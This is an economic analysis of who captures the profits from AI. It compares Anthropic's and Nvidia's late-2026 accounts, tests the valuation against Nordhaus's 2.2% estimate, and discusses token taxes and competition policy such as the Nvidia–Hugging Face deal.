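If the industry earns $100 billion of gross profit a year and each developer must spend $10 billion a year to keep up, ten developers can survive. If that cost then triples every year while gross profit only doubles, there is room for six after one year, four after two and two after three. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on compute to train leading models rose about threefold a year over 15 years. They consider it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

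So far revenue has grown much faster than compute spending, at least for Anthropic. OpenAI's annualised revenue in November 2026 was nearly four times its 2025 total. The fast growth of two large developers at the same time is evidence against the market narrowing to a single winner. However, neither company's accounts show the minimum a developer must spend to stay competitive, and other developers could be falling behind.

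New entrants have also overcome the cost. xAI had one of the top three models within 17 months of its founding. OpenAI had a clear lead with GPT-4 in September 2023, but 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4 by November 2024. Followers can save money through distillation, which means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers.

Lack of computing capacity may limit developers behind the leaders more than the cost of training does. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, because demand was more than its chips could handle. Moonshot planned to release the model for other companies to download and run on their own machines. That solves the capacity problem for users, but most of the revenue may then go to the companies that host the model.

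The third premise is about applications. If Tern earns more from law firms than it pays for the model behind its letters, a model developer could sell the letters itself. Google and Microsoft have already added AI to their office software. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put those companies' competitors at a disadvantage.

Anthropic's accounts give this premise little support. The company still relies heavily on cloud marketplaces to reach customers, and the split between usage fees and subscriptions doesn't show how many customers come for its own applications rather than its models. Google and Microsoft already own the email and document programs that office workers use, so Teece's work on complementary assets suggests that moving into applications may help them more than it helps a developer that has to build such programs from scratch.

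Mowshowitz puts most weight on the last premise in his reading of the prospectus. He concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its AI improves its own successors, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop, in which a developer with better models than its rivals makes faster progress on the next version. The lead grows as long as further progress doesn't become too hard too quickly. Interconnects adds that closed developers may pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

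The prospectus shows that Anthropic intends to do this. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic will do it first, since the company describes as a threat that rivals could do it sooner. Raschka's figures don't show the gap steadily widening either, with Kimi K3.1 Pro only 64 days behind on release.

However, the gap in performance can grow even if the lag in days stays the same. If the best models improve by 20 points a year on some test, a follower three months behind trails by 5 points. If AI-assisted research speeds progress up to 80 points a year, the same three-month lag becomes a 20-point gap, and customers may pay much more for the better model. Raschka also counts only models that the public can use, so a developer that keeps a stronger one for its own research has a longer lead than his figures show.

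Followers can also speed up their own research by buying access to the leader's public models or downloading slightly older ones. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a company with less data can catch up if each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. The filings can't show which effect is stronger, because that depends on research that companies don't publish.

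### The case that suppliers keep a large share

In 2024, Korinek and Vipra described fierce competition among AI developers and a near-monopoly in the chips they need. If both continue, developers will compete away their profits while paying high prices for computing. The latest accounts of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, look like strong evidence for this.

| $ billion | Nvidia, three months to 25 October 2026 | Anthropic, July–September 2026 |
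| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | 115.8 | 17.0 |
| Operating result | 77.5 | −0.6 |
| Operating margin | 67% | −3% |
| Net result | 65.3 | −23.3 |

Nvidia's operating profit figure is from 凤凰网's *黄仁勋辞职后首份财报，英伟达第三财季净利润增长105%* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, and its net profit figure is from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). The operating results are the fairer comparison because nearly all of Anthropic's net loss came from revaluing convertible notes. Nvidia's net profit for the quarter was almost four times Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.92 billion in 2025, its most recent full-year result.

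Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of third-quarter revenue on compute. Chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data centre's cost. If Anthropic had used only Nvidia's chips, at most about 31 cents of each dollar of revenue would therefore have become Nvidia's operating profit. The real figure is lower because cloud companies take a margin and Anthropic also uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

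Anthropic's mix of chips is also the best evidence against the claim that one supplier can dictate prices. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024, but that market excludes the specialised chips that Google and Amazon design. Anthropic's five-year leases through Broadcom are for Google's chips. But those suppliers also want a profit, so using several of them may reduce Nvidia's profit by more than it reduces the suppliers' combined profit.

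Developers have little power to bargain over capacity they have already ordered. Anthropic has committed to spend $900.9 billion, and it owes large parts of that even if its customers stop paying, which supports the case that suppliers will keep the gains. The contracts' prices are blacked out, so it is unclear how much of the money will be suppliers' profit and how much will pay for electricity, buildings and chip manufacturing.

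The comparison with Nvidia also mixes two periods. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers a chip, while a buyer that expects the chip to last six years spreads the cost over that time. A $60,000 chip adds $60,000 to Nvidia's revenue in the quarter it is delivered but only $10,000 a year to the buyer's expenses. During a construction boom, suppliers therefore look very profitable before anyone knows whether their customers will earn the money back.

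Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the quarter, almost as much as final users outside China spent on generative AI in the whole year to June 2026. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that spending at about $110 billion in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*. Some of Nvidia's chips do other work, such as choosing advertisements, and customers bought some because they expect demand to grow. But users' payments can't yet support purchases on that scale, so Nvidia's profit currently depends on cloud companies and investors who expect much more revenue later.

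Nvidia's profit shows early signs of levelling off. The company expects revenue of about $130 billion in its next quarter, with a gross margin of 71–72%, down from 74.8%, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of its filing. That quarter has 14 weeks instead of 13, so gross profit would be about $6.6 billion a week, almost the same as in the quarter just ended. This is only one quarter's forecast, and it excludes sales of data-centre computing chips to China. Nvidia has also raised its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion, so it shares some of the risk if demand falls.

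### Whether the share price and the 2% can both be right

Nordhaus's estimate is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's share price. To justify the offer price, which values it at $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would need a yearly profit of about $186 billion by 2036. If that profit were 2.2% of the value its products created, which is Nordhaus's more exact figure, the products would have to create about $8.5 trillion a year, more than a quarter of today's American economy.

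| Share of value that sellers keep | Value needed for Anthropic's $186 billion | Value needed if Nvidia also keeps earning at its current rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.2% | $8.5 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 10% | $1.9 trillion | $4.5 trillion |
| 30% | $0.6 trillion | $1.5 trillion |

The last column adds Nvidia's latest quarterly profit multiplied by four, or $261 billion. Both companies' profits have to come out of the value that AI creates, so checking each company separately makes the prices look easier to justify than they are. The column overstates the problem a little because some of Nvidia's chips are used for things other than AI.

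The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add $2.6–4.4 trillion of productivity a year, and Anthropic calculated about $3.4 trillion for the United States if every workplace adopted 2025 models. If Anthropic captured 2.2% of the value its products create, those products alone would have to create nearly twice the top of McKinsey's range and two and a half times Anthropic's figure. At 10% they would need to create a little over half of Anthropic's figure, and at 30% less than a fifth.

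The division by 2.2% isn't a like-for-like calculation, for several reasons.

Nordhaus counted only the extra profit from innovation, while the $186 billion includes the ordinary return investors expect from any business. If Anthropic had $500 billion invested by 2036 and an ordinary return were 10%, Nordhaus's measure would exclude $50 billion of its profit. The remaining $136 billion would imply $6.2 trillion of value.

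His 2.2% also covers the whole life of an innovation, and the innovator's share starts at about 7% and shrinks over time. A developer that replaces its models every few months always sells new products, so 7% may be the better figure for a single year. That would imply about $2.7 trillion.

The required value is larger still because the 2.2% is the share that all innovators keep, including chipmakers, cloud companies and software firms. If Anthropic received a third of that share, the total value would have to be about $25 trillion a year, close to the size of the American economy, so at least one assumption would have to be wrong.

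The price is also in 2036 dollars, and the economy will be larger by then. If American output grows 4% a year including inflation, it will reach about $44 trillion, and $8.5 trillion will be 19% of that output instead of 28%.

The check therefore shows only that buyers are assuming either that Anthropic will keep a share of the gains several times the historical average or that its products will transform the economy. It can't prove that the share price is too high. The Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional bank of the US central bank, estimated that American private firms would spend about $280 billion on AI of every kind in 2026. The $745 billion of revenue that Anthropic alone would need to earn the $186 billion profit is more than two and a half times that amount.

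If Anthropic's products created $1.9 trillion of value a year, the company would earn enough to justify its valuation by keeping 10% of that value, leaving 90% for users, suppliers and everyone else. People who expect users to keep most of the gains can therefore accept the valuation, unless they also expect the gains to be small or the developers' share to fall to a few percent.

### Taxation

A tax on developers' profits would raise little money while developers make losses. Even if they earned the profits investors hope for, the tax would be modest compared with the value created. At a 25% tax rate, an after-tax profit of $186 billion implies $248 billion before tax and $62 billion for governments. If Anthropic kept 10% of the value its products create, $62 billion would be about 3% of that value.

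If users keep most of the gains, governments would collect more through existing taxes. A law firm that saves money with AI pays tax on its higher profit, and a worker who earns more pays income tax. Some gains would go untaxed, such as the free time of an employee who finishes early or the $300 a tenant saves by asking a free chatbot for a letter.

Who would bear a tax on tokens depends on who has market power. Suppose Tern's model supplier charges $10 per million tokens and the government adds a $1 tax. If competition has already pushed the price down to cost, the supplier would have to charge $11, and the law firms would pay the whole tax. A monopolist with straight-line demand and a constant cost per token would raise its price by only 50 cents and pay the other half itself. A token tax meant to make AI companies pay would therefore work worst in the market where users already get most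 of the benefit.

Korinek and Vipra describe how digital platforms lost money for years before a few survivors earned monopoly rents, or profits above what it takes to keep a business running. In principle, a government can tax these profits heavily without discouraging useful investment, but they are hard to distinguish from a reward for risk. Investors who backed Anthropic early also backed companies that failed, and a tax on only the winners would lower the return on all of their investments together.

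Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI are all American, so profit taxes on them would mainly benefit the United States. Other governments would have to rely on taxing the incomes and spending of AI users in their own countries.

### Competition policy

Authorities can do most for users by keeping it easy to switch between models. Korinek and Vipra suggest common technical standards, so that a business can replace one model with another without rewriting its software, and services like OpenRouter that offer many developers' models in one place. These measures cost little and seem needed, since most companies in the Azure data hardly used a second model.

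The feedback loop in AI research would call for stronger measures. Korinek and Vipra propose requiring leading developers to share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most capable tools. They acknowledge that this could also spread dangerous abilities. The case for it therefore depends on how far ahead the leader is, and with open-weight models a few months behind, it isn't strong yet.

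If current profits are the guide, chips deserve more attention than models. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, secwatch.observer reports. People download hundreds of thousands of open-weight models from Hugging Face's website, and those models are the main source of cheap competition for closed developers. Korinek and Vipra warn that mergers between companies at different stages of the supply chain can shut rivals out of something they need. Hugging Face could, for example, favour models that run best on Nvidia's chips. Such mergers can also lower prices, because one company takes a single margin where two would each have taken their own. Nvidia benefits when more people run open-weight models, so it has a good reason to keep the site useful, but less reason to help the models run on a competitor's chips.

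The cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic, which is both their customer and their rival, raise a similar concern. Such arrangements can fall outside merger rules because nobody has bought the whole company. Korinek and Vipra give the example of Microsoft, which in 2024 hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and paid it $650 million for a licence.

### What low profits say about AI's worth

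In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's customers paid nearly seven times what its AI cost to run. The company's operating loss came from other spending, mostly on research. The loss is therefore not a sign that the technology is worth little, although critics sometimes interpret AI developers' losses that way.

Losses could also come from competition. If ten developers offered equally good models at cost, none would make a profit, and their customers would keep all of the value. The thousandfold fall in the price of GPT-4-level ability is this kind of gain for customers, and it appears in developers' accounts only as lower prices.

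Low profits are therefore compatible with AI being worth a great deal or very little, and only evidence from users can show which is true. That evidence is still limited, with large savings on particular tasks but small effects on pay and national productivity. Nvidia's profits are not evidence of AI's actual value, because they reflect what its customers expect AI to be worth. Many British railway investors in the 1840s lost money even though their suppliers were paid in full.
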